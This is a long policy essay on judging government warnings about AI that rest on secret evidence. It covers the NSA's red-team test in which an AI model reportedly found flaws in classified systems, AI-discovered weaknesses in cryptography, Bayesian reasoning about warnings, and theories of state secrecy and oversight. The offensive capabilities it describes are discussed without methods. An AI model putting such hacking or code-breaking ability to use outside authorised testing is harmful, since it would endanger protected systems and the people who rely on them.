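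| CAISI's reports on American models | Officials, and probably the developer | Good for unreleased models, weak for the overall results of models on sale |

The strongest objection to a secret threshold is that developers cannot predict whether it will cover their models. For example, a small company might be training a model to find and repair software faults. The same skill is useful for hacking, so the threshold might cover the model. The company can ask the government, which partly answers the objection. However, officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, and by then the company will have spent most of its money on training. If it had known the threshold a year earlier, it could have limited the model's hacking skills or set aside time for the review.

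A developer also cannot easily contest a decision. Hickok notes that employees without security clearance may never learn how their model scored. Suppose the NSA's test includes a puzzle whose solution is on an obscure website, and the model has memorised it. The developer's engineers could spot the mistake in minutes if they saw the question, but without it they can only say that they disagree. The order also gives the developer no right to sue.

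Hickok compares the system with drug approval and vehicle testing, where governments publish their criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because publishing crash-test results doesn't help anyone cause crashes, whereas a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help a criminal choose a tool. Hickok also goes too far in saying that nobody can obtain the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests. Classified material is exempt, but Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows that requests can still produce other records.

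Researchers outside government have lost a shared baseline. Companies choose their own tests and settings, so two companies' scores are often hard to compare. CAISI could run the same tests on many models and publish its methods, and a university could then check its own methods against CAISI's results. When the tests are secret, the university cannot tell whether it disagrees with the government about a model or has measured something else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to strengthen the order, warns against accepting AI's outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

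Hickok doubts that many allied governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, given that it is a spy agency. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

Some people defend the arrangement by arguing that only the NSA can do the work. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. But Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, though it is small and short of money. Even if VandeHei is right, that is a reason for the NSA to run the tests, and CAISI could still publish a summary of the results, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

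## What happens when officials warn of AI dangers they cannot show?

In 2026 the American public twice heard alarming claims about AI that rested on secret evidence. In June a senator repeated what the head of the NSA had told him about a test of Anthropic's Mythos model, and people online were soon claiming that AI had hacked the agency. In December the NSA announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, but did not say which cryptography was affected. That warning also caused confusion, but it came with advice that people could follow, and the companies cleared up part of the confusion within three days.

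### What Warner said about Mythos

At a hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that companies should have to let the government test their most advanced models before release. In support, he said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours rather than weeks.

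The remark could describe very different events. Mythos might have taken control of secret networks from outside without help, or it might have found flaws for people already inside. "Our" systems could be the NSA's or the whole government's.

Shashank Joshi quoted Warner in an Economist article about the government's restrictions on Mythos. The quotation was accurate, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, but over a weekend social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". Joshi then posted that it would be a mistake to take the remark literally. Joshi thought the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats. "Surely" suggests that Joshi was inferring this from how such tests usually work, so even readers who saw the correction learned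 little about this test. Most people probably didn't see it, as Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of media, told Straight Arrow that corrections rarely travel as far as the original claim.

The test was an exercise, not an attack by outsiders. Straight Arrow, citing the International Business Times, reports that it was run by red teams, who attack an organisation's systems at its request to find weak points. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes a joint exercise by Anthropic's team and the agency, so the two accounts may differ on whether Anthropic took part.

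An unnamed American official gave the Associated Press a milder version, which TechRadar relays. The official said Mythos had found weaknesses within hours but had not necessarily exploited them. The difference is important because other defences may stop an attacker who tries to use a flaw. TechRadar made even this version sound more certain. In the summary above its article, it changed one official to "US officials" and dropped the word "necessarily", and in the subheading it said the government had confirmed the matter.

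| Claim | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos "broke into almost all" classified systems within hours | Warner, repeating Rudd at a public hearing | On the record, but second-hand |
| Mythos found flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them | An official who spoke to the Associated Press | Anonymous |
| It must have needed other tools and special conditions | Joshi | Inference |
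| AI hacked the NSA | Social media users | False |
| How many systems, what access Mythos had at the start, how much people helped | Nobody | Undisclosed |

Public evidence makes the milder version easy to believe. Anthropic said about 50 companies with early access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months, and Mozilla credited Mythos with helping it fix more than 400 security bugs in Firefox in April. Outsiders can examine a Firefox bug once Mozilla has fixed it. But these figures are about finding flaws in software and don't show whether Mythos could get through a defended classified network.

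Warner had a reasonable motive for speaking, since Congress can hardly debate mandatory testing if nobody may mention what the tests have found. But the false story would have been much harder to start if the quotation had included the words "in a test".

### The export order

Anthropic had released Fable 5, a consumer version of the same model, on 9 June, while Mythos remained available only to vetted partners. On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the Trump administration issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using the model in the United States or abroad. The company said it could comply only by suspending access for all customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. The shutdown lasted 19 days.

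Governments normally use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign buyers. Straight Arrow reports that this was the first time the United States had applied them directly to an AI model rather than to hardware, and that the legal basis was contested. It does not report the danger that officials gave as their reason.

Neither Straight Arrow nor TechRadar reports that the NSA's test led to the order. It may have, since officials who had just seen the results would have had reason to worry about foreign users, but other explanations fit the dates equally well. The release of Fable 5 three days earlier had given the public a version of the model for the first time, and the administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February.

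The order also cut off allied governments, including the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview in April. CAISI had reportedly received its instruction to stop publishing only days earlier. Together, the two measures left the public with fewer ways to check what Warner had said, though there is no evidence that officials intended the combination.

### How the cryptography warning began

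Cryptography is the mathematics that protects bank logins, private messages and much else online. Experts have long expected that powerful quantum computers, if anyone builds them, will break many of the methods now in use. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been in private talks with the government since the summer. They told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei named no source for this.

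The public warning came on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber director's office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", and judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate press release, which Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) quotes, the NSA said that the discoveries and existing concerns about quantum computing together presented "a significant threat".

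Both descriptions can be true. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and read them years later, once they have the means, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today still matters for secrets that must be kept for years. The NSA mentioned this practice in the press release but left readers to work out how it reconciled the two documents. Strictly speaking, "immediate and widespread" also leaves room for an immediate threat to a few targets.

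The advice was much clearer than the description of the danger. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) lists the main steps for owners of national security systems: inventory the cryptography they use, modernise it, and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the NSA suggested stopgaps for systems that could not yet move to the new standards. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster move.

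Most of this was worth doing anyway, like the advice in the Five Eyes statement of June. Federal agencies already had to move important systems by about 2030 because of quantum computers. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, gave calmer advice. He told organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised most others to improve their general security and take a measured approach.

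### Three days of guessing

The timing of the NSA's warning caused one avoidable misunderstanding. Two days earlier, on 30 November, Anthropic had published research on theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but no threat to systems in use. Otto presented the warning as following from that research, but it was about something else. Matishak and Martin recognized that possibility because the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural and had left the standards in question unchanged.

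On 3 December NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that this confidence seemed to concern the published research, not the private discoveries. British officials confirmed that a previously undisclosed discovery existed, but they too saw no immediate threat.

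People with some inside knowledge gave differing impressions of how serious the matter was. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that it was "a big deal" and that the company had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Other experts tried to work out the affected methods from the NSA's list of things to remove. Soghoian understood that the people who knew the answer had promised to keep it secret and risked losing access to further information if they spoke.

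Investors had to guess as well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged while shares in cybersecurity companies soared. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. By 5 December an American official felt the need to tell reporters, "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food."

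Soghoian worried mainly that an organisation replacing its cryptography in a panic would spend more than one that planned the work, and might take important systems offline by mistake. A vague warning can therefore do harm even when its advice is good.

### Did the NSA ask companies to stop?

*The New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) relays the newspaper's account in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. The agency reportedly wanted any further work to go to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

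Two unnamed people then told Reuters that Google had paused too. According to the Reuters report, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported the request, but thought it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

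The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to the Reuters sources. Researchers doing sensitive cryptographic work with AI might need American security clearances, and the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

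The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but the request probably happened in some form. Three news organisations reported it, though they may have relied on some of the same people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about how companies conduct such sensitive work, which would be odd if it had made none. An agency could truthfully say that it was not slowing AI in general while it held up one narrow field.

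### The joint statement of 5 December

The companies' own account is short. In the joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they disclosed that:

- researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models;
- the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed;
- they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not "an immediate threat to the public";
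- they had nothing to do with the research that Anthropic had published on 30 November;
- both companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when;
- both would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

The last item is more persuasive than the reassurances because it will cost the companies money. It suggests they take the danger seriously but think they have months to deal with it.

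OpenAI and Anthropic did not identify the affected cryptography. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that they also did not make clear whether the weaknesses only reduce its safety margin or break it completely. The companies said openly that they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and they announced no pause.

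The case for hiding the methods is obvious, but the case for hiding the dates is less clear. The dates might help a rival estimate how long similar work would take, but they would also show how long the government and the companies had waited before warning anyone. The phrase "always existed" also does not establish who found the weaknesses first. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, already knew about them, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

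### Goldwasser's case for continuing the research

The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had published an article the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports limited secrecy. Goldwasser considers it essential to disclose dangerous discoveries responsibly, particularly when experts need time to assess them and prepare repairs, and she welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and researchers.

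But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing down the research itself. People trust a cryptographic system because skilled researchers have spent years trying to break it and failed. If friendly researchers stop trying, the system is no stronger, and its users know less about its faults. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quoted her would also benefit from fewer restrictions, but these interests don't determine whether her argument is sound.

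Intelligence officials still had a reason to want a pause. VandeHei reports a fear that China could steal the companies' work, and spies cannot steal a result that nobody has produced. How much a pause helps depends on how soon Chinese researchers would produce the same result themselves. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. In May, CAISI put the gap at about eight months. On either figure, rivals could catch up before many organisations had replaced their cryptography.

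A short pause while companies lock away their findings is therefore easier to defend than a long one. The arrangement *The New York Times* described, in which a small team continues working, might preserve some of the testing Goldwasser wants. But it would still exclude most of the world's cryptographers, the people most likely to notice a mistake.

### Which details could officials have released?

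The two cases called for different amounts of public detail. The people who run classified networks could act on the Mythos test, and they presumably received the full results in private. The public needed only enough to judge Warner's argument for a new law. In December, a very large number of organisations had to decide what to replace and how fast, and most of them will never receive a secret briefing.

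| Detail | What outsiders could have learned | Risk of helping attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Mythos found flaws or used them to get in | Which of two quite different dangers Warner meant | Very low |
| What access Mythos had at the start, in general terms | Whether an outside criminal could do the same | Low |
| How long a human team needed for the same task | What AI had added | Very low |
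| That the NSA's warning did not concern Anthropic's published research | Which standards they could still rely on | Very low |
| Whether the cryptographic weaknesses allow a practical attack | How urgently to act | Moderate, since it tells rivals whether to look |
| Which cryptography is affected | What to replace first | High, since it tells rivals where to look |

Officials could have released the first four on the day they spoke. The last is the hardest to release, because a rival who knows where a weakness lies can use its own models to look for it. But the NSA's guidance had already given experts enough to start guessing, including those who work for hostile governments. The secrecy may therefore have protected less than officials hoped, while ordinary organisations had to choose between competing guesses.

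Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk. Anthropic had just done something similar when it showed the research it later published to an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Such a panel could also read the unpublished findings and say how serious they are without naming the affected cryptography.

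## How much should a reader believe a warning whose evidence is withheld?

Senator Warner's remark about Mythos and the NSA's notice about cryptography gave the public claims it could not check. People still had to decide whether to act on them, and even ignoring them was a decision. A reader who cannot see the evidence can treat the warning itself as evidence. The less likely the agency would have been to issue the warning if there were no danger, the stronger that evidence is.

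### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this idea into a number. If D means that the danger is real and W means that the agency issues a warning, then:

P(D | W) = P(W | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(W | D) × P(D) + P(W | not D) × P(not D)]

P(D) is the prior, the probability the reader assigned to the danger before hearing the warning, and P(D | W) is the probability the reader should assign to it afterwards.

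Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that criminals can use a certain AI model to break into hospital networks. Suppose also that the agency would have a 90 per cent chance of issuing a warning if they can, and a 30 per cent chance if they can't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the agency would warn about 90 of those. It would also warn about 270 of the 900 harmless cases. The warning would be right in 90 of 360 cases, so hearing it should raise the reader's estimate from 10 to 25 per cent.

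Now suppose the agency is so nervous that it would warn with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger. It would then issue 720 false warnings alongside the 90 true ones, and a reader's belief in the danger should rise only from 10 to about 11 per cent. The table gives more cases, all with a prior of 10 per cent and an agency that catches nine real dangers in ten.

| Chance of a warning when there is no danger | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
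|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 77% | 1% |

The agency's skill at spotting real dangers matters much less here. If the agency with the 0.3 rate never missed a danger, its warning would raise belief to 27 per cent instead of 25.

Vague warnings do badly on this test, because an agency could issue them whether or not there was any danger.

The reader's prior also matters, so two people who trust an agency equally can still disagree about the danger. After a warning from the agency with the 0.3 rate, someone who started at 1 per cent should move to about 3 per cent, and someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 75.

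### How often would the agency cry wolf?

Nobody outside an agency knows its false-alarm rate, the chance that it would warn when there is no danger. A reader who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.8 should use the average, 0.55, which puts the probability of danger after a warning at about 15 per cent. Better information about the agency can change that figure substantially.

An agency's track record is less useful for judging a warning than it seems. The public can count the warnings that came true but not the dangers that analysts considered and dismissed, so it rarely sees how often analysts are right to stay silent. A record of easy forecasts, like most of those in Annex B, is also a poor guide to rare disasters.

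Readers can sometimes learn more from the incentives of those giving the warning. Officials are more likely to lose their jobs for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes, so they have a reason to warn too often. Agencies may also want money, new powers or support for a policy, as the case of Iraq showed.

For the same reason, a statement deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests. The British prime minister's office reportedly tried to suppress the assessment of ecosystem collapse because it was too negative. A government that did so would be unlikely to invent the danger. If the false-alarm rate for such a warning were 0.05, a reader's belief would rise from 10 to 67 per cent. The NSA's statement in December that it saw no "immediate and widespread threat" is harder to classify. The agency wanted organisations to replace their cryptography faster,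 which gave it a reason to exaggerate, but it also had to avoid causing panic.

Agreement helps only when the sources are independent. If a second agency with the same 0.9 and 0.3 rates reached the same conclusion from its own evidence, belief would rise from 25 per cent to 50. If it had only read the first agency's report, belief should stay at 25. The six cyber security agencies that signed the Five Eyes statement share intelligence with one another, so their signatures are much weaker evidence than six separate warnings. Mozilla's account of the bugs that Mythos helped it fix is a more useful check on claims about that model, because Mozilla had its own evidence.

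### Why silence is hard to read

In the table, silence from a careful agency is very reassuring, but the calculation assumes that the agency has looked for the danger and is free to speak.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a similar problem in business and explained why customers should often treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose AI companies know their models' scores on a safety test and can prove them at no cost. Scores range from 0 to 100, and every score is equally common. If customers assume that silent companies average 50, every company with a higher score will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

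It depends on customers knowing that the company has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are nevertheless reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without harming the business. His answer was that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. In the AI example, suppose half the companies never ran the test. A company with a poor score can now hide among them. If companies publish only scores above a cut-off t, measured as a fraction of 100, the silent group's average must equal the cut-off:

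(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × t × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t) = t

The solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Companies that scored below 41 stay silent, and even customers who understand the game perfectly treat them as if they had scored 41.

An intelligence agency may also withhold information because releasing it would break the law or expose an informant, or simply out of habit. The National Intelligence University (2024) acknowledges that American agencies have historically leaned towards classifying almost anything, even when the public already knows it, and gives their work on the origin of COVID-19 as an example. Readers can infer less from an agency's silence on a subject the more it classifies by default.

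Readers also have to guess what an agency would like them to believe. A company wants customers to think its model is safe, so a result it withholds is more likely to be bad. A government might hide a danger if it wants to promote American AI, or a reassuring result if it wants more power over AI companies. CAISI appears to have published nothing on American models after the June order, so the lack of a report on a particular model is no evidence about that model.

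People tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another player or withhold it. Players mostly disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of intelligence warnings seldom get such feedback. An article on VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". A government could do the same for its citizens by saying that it has tested a model and is withholding the result, which would at least rule out the possibility that nobody had tested it.

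### Can the public agree to secrecy?

Even if a warning is probably true, citizens may object that they should not have to take it on trust. Officials can win an argument by citing secret evidence that nobody else can examine or answer. In 2006 the US attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said that a warrantless wiretapping programme had been extremely helpful in protecting the country, but that he could not give examples because they were secret. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007), calls this arguing from "suppressed evidence". Warner argued for compulsory testing of AI models in the same way.

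*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) describes a conflict within democracy. Voters need information to hold officials to account, but some policies that voters would support can work only in secret. As a solution, Dennis Thompson and Amy Gutmann proposed debating the secrecy itself. They would let a government hide the details of a policy if it discloses the policy and the fact that its details are secret. Citizens can then decide in advance whether they accept the arrangement, and review the details later.

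The American system for evaluating AI models passes part of this test. President Trump's order told the public that there would be secret tests of hacking ability, and critics have been able to argue about them. The unpublished rules for reviewing models fail the test because citizens cannot debate a policy they cannot read. Annex B also falls short. Its drafters disclosed that they had used intelligence assessments, but the government has offered no later review of them.

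Sagar objects that explaining why something is secret can reveal the secret. If officials explained why they could not discuss one foreign laboratory, they would show that they had a source there. The executive whose conduct is in question usually judges whether an explanation is too risky, so officials can give reasons too general for anyone to test. For decades, American officials refused to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies, saying that doing so might expose sources and methods.

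That example now counts against him. The secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood points out in *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), a review of Sagar's later book, that Congress has since removed long-standing barriers to disclosing the budget. Sagar's objection is also much weaker for rules than for informants, because officials could, without endangering anyone, explain why they want to hide an unclassified review procedure.

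Sagar is equally doubtful about asking legislators or judges to examine secrets on the public's behalf. Legislators from the president's party may protect the president, and opponents may use what they learn for political gain. Judges tend to defer to intelligence officials. Officials can also leave overseers out, as when most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the wiretapping programme from the news. Later inquiries depend on a new government releasing the evidence, and it may release only what embarrasses its rivals. Sagar argues that in each case citizens still have to rely on people they cannot check.

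Aftergood responds that between 1996 and 2012 an appeals panel inside the American executive completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed, and partly overturned them in another 41 per cent. These figures show that officials sometimes overrule other officials, which Sagar's theory gives little reason to expect. They cover only disputed cases, so they do not show that two thirds of all American secrets are unjustified.

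The figures also help a reader judge how much an overseer's approval is worth. By Bayes' rule, approval is fairly good evidence when it comes from a panel that often refuses, but no evidence when it comes from a committee that always approves. Sagar's argument shows that citizens cannot be certain an overseer is honest, but they can rarely be certain about open evidence either.

Sagar also rejects the opposite extreme, in which citizens dismiss anything they cannot see. A democracy that authorises secrecy has accepted that some information must stay secret, so its citizens would be inconsistent if they ignored information just because it is secret. In the hospital example, a reader who stayed at 10 per cent after a warning would be assuming that the agency was as likely to issue one when there was no danger as when there was.

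### Can necessity justify it?

In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2026), Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that necessity does not give governments the authority to keep secrets, though they often claim it does. Suppose citizens agree that officials must answer for their actions except when a threat passes some level of seriousness. With each new threat, officials can argue that the level is too high, and eventually the exception replaces the rule. Britain's government blocked the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war with a veto meant for exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner observed that the most important minutes would always count as exceptional.

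Mokrosinska allows that necessity may vindicate secrecy afterwards, so that people are glad officials kept a secret they had no right to keep. This seems right about some wartime secrets, but it is little help to anyone who has to judge a warning today. Such vindication also requires the government to reveal the secret eventually, since people cannot be glad about a secret they never learn of. The slide she describes is a danger rather than a certainty, because legislators can set time limits and panels can reverse decisions.

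Another defence relies on the idea that political authority is "content-independent", which roughly means that a valid law binds people whatever it says. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* examines secret uses of power in light of this idea. The idea might explain why a company should obey a lawful order to delay a model without seeing the evidence, but it cannot explain why anyone should believe the warning behind the order, because belief depends on evidence and nobody can owe belief to an official.

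### Secrets that nobody knows about

A reader of Annex B knows that it draws on intelligence assessments, and can discount it or ask for more. David Pozen calls this kind of secret shallow in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

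Pozen argues that most of the benefits of secrecy don't require hiding the fact that a secret exists. The justices of the US Supreme Court, for example, can speak frankly in private even though everyone knows they meet. Deep secrecy, where outsiders don't know there is a secret, creates further problems. Outsiders who could correct a mistake don't know there is anything to correct, and a small group of like-minded officials is more likely to talk itself into an error. Freedom-of-information requests don't help much, because people have to know what to ask for. Ruth Chambers could request the British ecosystem assessment because its existence was public. Pozen also doubts that citizens can consent to deep secrets, since they would be agreeing to actions they could know nothing about.

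Some plans fail if anyone suspects them. Pozen imagines health officials who discover a new virus and at first say nothing because they do not know whether it is dangerous. An early announcement might cause needless panic, but silence stops people from taking precautions. Pozen notes that health officials have no special expertise in weighing panic against the public's right to protect itself. He concludes that deep secrecy is sometimes useful but makes a bad general rule.

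The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 are a real case of the same kind, since the public reportedly learned of them only after months of private talks. Even a general announcement before then would have encouraged rivals to start looking. Pozen thinks such secrecy is easier to accept when officials have clear legal authority, face a crisis, pursue a narrow and uncontroversial aim, would cause severe harm by speaking, and admit what they did as soon as they can. The cryptography case meets the conditions on aim and harm fairly well, but outsiders cannot judge how promptly officials spoke without knowing when the weaknesses were discovered.

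If the government has also held back several AI models in secret, as Axios reported, that practice does much worse, because its legal basis is unclear. Pozen recommends that officials disclose the kinds of action they have taken, their reasons and the laws they relied on, while keeping the specifics secret. For AI, they could publish the number of models they tested and delayed each year, which seems unlikely to help hackers.

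### True information that does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Three of his categories apply to warnings about AI. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, and the prompts that GAO's investigators used to obtain attack plans might also count. A general idea can be dangerous because a skilled person may need only to hear that something is possible. Public information can become more dangerous when an expert draws attention to it, because attackers have many options and do not know which are best.

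Officials can be reluctant to publish anything at all because a warning can draw attention to the danger it describes. An agency that warned about one particular way to misuse a biology model would be telling attackers where to start. But almost any useful warning draws attention to something, so officials who always stayed silent for this reason would almost never give a useful warning.

Concealing information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an enemy who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that people with access to secrets overrate the danger of publication because their power comes from that access. Kantrowitz argued that openness in peacetime would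 make a country stronger even in purely military terms.

His case is persuasive when defenders can use the information quickly, as when software companies repair a flaw within days of learning about it. It is much less persuasive when the information is a recipe for a virus, which an attacker could use long before anyone had developed and distributed a vaccine. Bostrom did not try to settle how the harms of information compare with its benefits, and he warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

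His argument can make missing evidence less suspicious, because an honest agency would also withhold a dangerous recipe. But it does not make the warning more likely to be true, because an agency with no evidence could give the same excuse.

### Is some of the evidence better than none?

A partial release helps readers who know how officials chose what to publish, but it can badly mislead those who don't. Suppose a dangerous model would produce an alarming result in half of all tests, and a safe one would do so by chance in a tenth. A reader who thinks a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous learns that it produced an alarming result. If officials ran only one test, the reader's estimate should rise to 36 per cent. If they ran ten and would have disclosed only that at least one was alarming, the estimate should rise to only about 15 per cent, because a safe model has a 65 per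 cent chance of producing at least one alarming result in ten tests, and a dangerous one is almost certain to do so.

A reader who wrongly assumed there had been only one test would therefore be far too worried. If the model was safe, that reader would have been better off if officials had released nothing. Officials could prevent this mistake by publishing the number of tests, which would reveal nothing about their content.

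Real documents are harder to interpret than test scores. In a televised address on 16 July 2026, President Trump presented declassified documents about election security and China's acquisition of American voter data. An international affairs professor warned in Columbia Gorge News that a released record may be a raw report, a fragment of a message, one source's claim or a draft. Readers who mistake any of these for the agencies' considered judgement will give it too much weight. Bostrom thought that when partial information creates the danger, the best remedy may be to provide more information.

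Visible gaps can also make people distrust what remains. In 2016 the American government released, with redactions, 28 pages from a congressional inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The pages had long been central to claims that the government was covering up Saudi involvement. Nyhan (2016) describes experiments that tested how redactions affect documents meant to weaken belief in a conspiracy theory. The redactions made the documents less effective, and Nyhan concluded that withholding information can suggest a cover-up where none exists. But hiding the cuts would give readers who later discovered them better grounds for suspicion. A short reason beside each cut might help, though the experiments did not settle that.

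There is less evidence on whether openness raises trust in general. Lawfare describes a survey of 1,000 Americans about their views of the intelligence agencies, but its first round was meant to set a baseline, so it cannot show what a release would change. In three survey experiments about American interference abroad, people cared much more about how a policy turned out than about how officials had made it. They objected to secrecy somewhat more when it brought no clear operational advantage, as is roughly the case with the unpublished AI review rules.

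Released evidence may also have less effect when the accused country disputes it. In another set of experiments, Americans read a fictional story in which Iran or Qatar attacked American commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. Everyone saw evidence of who was responsible, but some read that the accused country had admitted the attack and others read that it had denied it. Those who read the denial were less keen to escalate. None of these experiments involved AI, but a foreign laboratory accused of hiding a dangerous model would presumably deny it too.

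## Who can check secret findings on the public's behalf?

The public has more reason to believe secret evidence if someone independent has examined it. In Britain and the United States, legislators, auditors, scientists and judges can do this to some extent. Few of them seem to have looked closely at the secret evidence about AI, and those with the most access usually face the tightest restrictions on publishing what they see.

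### Parliament and Congress

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of nine MPs and peers whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints. They read secret papers and question the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Ministers can refuse them some material. The prime minister can also remove passages from their reports if publication would harm the agencies' work, and asterisks mark the cuts.

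The committee could investigate much of the secret evidence behind British warnings about AI, because it oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation and, through GCHQ, the NCSC. Its powers over AISI, which belongs to the science department, are less clear. The Justice and Security Act 2013 lets the committee look beyond the three main agencies only at activities named in a memorandum it has agreed with the prime minister. The memorandum dates from 2013, ten years before AISI existed, and no published amendment seems to add the institute. The committee could therefore ask GCHQ about any help it gives AISI, but probably could not insist on seeing AISI's own secret results. The House of Commons science committee can question AISI's staff but has no regular access to secrets. Ministers could extend the intelligence committee's remit to AISI by amending the memorandum, which would not need a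 new law.

The Intelligence and Security Committee does not seem to have published an inquiry into AI, and governments have obstructed it on other subjects. In 2018 the committee cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it question the officers involved. It sent the prime minister its report on Russian interference in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election.

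The American intelligence committees have more power. The law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed", and the committees can issue subpoenas and influence budgets. Under the Senate's rules, the full chamber can vote to release a secret over the president's objection, but it has never done so. In 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the Senate committee published only a summary of about 500 pages from its study of CIA interrogations, which was about 6,700 pages long. CIA officers had improperly searched computers that the committee's staff were using while they worked on the study.

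On AI, the best-known result of this access is Senator Warner's remark that Mythos had broken into classified systems. Warner could tell the public about the test, but he couldn't give enough detail for anyone to judge it. A short written summary, agreed with the NSA beforehand, would have been more useful than one sentence at a hearing.

### Auditors

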